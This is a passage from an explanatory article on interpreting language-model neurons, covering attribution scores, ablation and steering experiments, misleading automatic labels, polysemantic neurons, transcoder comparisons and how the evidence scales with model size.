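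This is good evidence that some neurons represent the intermediate step, but it doesn't show that the 23 neurons are the whole mechanism. They are only 9% of the neurons that passed the threshold. The researchers also knew which steps the earlier study had found, and among 257 neurons with descriptions, a few would probably fit almost any plausible step. The multiplier matters too, because multiplying an activation by −4 changes it far more than removing the neuron would.

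A test of a single neuron gives stronger evidence in this respect. Neuron 8,079 in layer 23 had the highest score in the "Say a capital" group. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values between 0 and 2 on 50 questions about different cities. In most cases, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, so the neuron's role was not limited to the Dallas question.

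When Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on the same 50 questions, it sorted the neurons into 64 groups without human help. They then zeroed each group that was present on the Dallas question, for which the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Of the 25 groups in the published results, only "capital city first token" changed the top answer when zeroed, making the model answer "Texas". Zeroing "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%, and zeroing "capital city initiation" lowered it to 87.9%. The probability stayed at 94% or more for each of the other 22 groups, some of which had specific labels with no obvious connection to the question, such as "Hawaii Hilo". A group can evidently pass an attribution threshold and receive a clear label while making almost no difference to the answer.

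A second experiment shows that a label can also be misleading. It used a prompt that sometimes led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its responses.

| Group label | Neurons | Harmful advice with group at zero | Harmful advice with group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
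| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups are impressive because changing a few neurons made harmful advice about three times as common. The direction of the effect also matched the first group's label. But switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, when the label implied an increase, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it, when the label implied a decrease. Arora and colleagues conclude that the 51-neuron group is probably responsible for following instructions in general. A safety team that relied on these labels without running the interventions would have made some of its edits in the wrong direction.

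### Neurons with more than one meaning

Descriptions of neurons usually come from the texts on which each neuron is most active, but the same neuron may respond to something else at lower activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on words for family members and 2 on legal contracts. Its description would probably mention only families. If the prompt under study is a legal contract, that description is wrong for it, but the neuron could still have a high attribution score on that prompt if its gradient is large.

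In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, a separate network that learns to imitate an MLP using many features, only a few of which are active at once. They tested how easy it was to tell which unit a text had activated. Neurons did about as well as features when the texts came from the top of each unit's activation range, but clearly worse when the texts came from the whole range. The texts that activated a neuron more weakly often fell into several groups, each with its own theme.

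A neuron can represent different concepts at different activation levels, so a method called NeuronLens links each concept to a range of activation values instead of to the whole neuron. A simpler precaution is to check a neuron's description against texts where its activation is close to its value on the prompt. Positive and negative activations also need separate descriptions because they push the output in opposite directions.

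Some concepts may not have a dedicated neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. In the MoE model Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the best neuron was most active on the right phrase in 20.1% of cases, perhaps because the model has many more neurons.

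In the same study, many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons. In late layers, these features accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 83% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Neurons therefore remain useful units in the larger model. But Shabalin and Piotrowski think a larger share of the features matched neurons because the transcoders had the same number of features at every size while the number of neurons grew. The trend doesn't show that neurons become easier to interpret as models grow.

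### What the evidence supports at each size

For models with up to about 10 billion parameters, researchers can use attribution scores to find candidate neurons, build circuits from them and test those circuits thoroughly. The evidence supports claims about specific behaviours, such as the use of "Texas" as an intermediate step, when the interventions include suitable controls. Even at this size, researchers still need to test automatic descriptions before accepting them.

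In models with 10 to about 35 billion parameters, gradients are still a reasonable way to shortlist neurons. Zhang and colleagues' comparisons with exact patching cover models with up to 32 billion parameters, and patching a few hundred neurons is feasible at that size. In MoE models, researchers should let the routing change during these checks. Yao and colleagues use their scores to generate hypotheses about which neurons matter, which is a sensible approach for all models in this range.

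For models with around 70 billion parameters, the evidence shows only that the gradients of typical neurons predict the effects of small changes well, and that a handful of units can break the entire model. Neither result shows that the top-ranked neurons for a behaviour cause it, so a researcher would have to test those neurons in that model before claiming that they do. Gradients may work just as well in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but this is an extrapolation because there is no such evidence at that size.

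Outsiders can't run these tests on closed models because computing a gradient or zeroing a neuron requires the model's weights and activations. Companies that sell access to a model usually provide only its output text and sometimes a few token probabilities. When Anthropic's researchers published their explanation of the Dallas question, other researchers could look for the same steps in Llama, but they couldn't check the result in the models Anthropic had studied.
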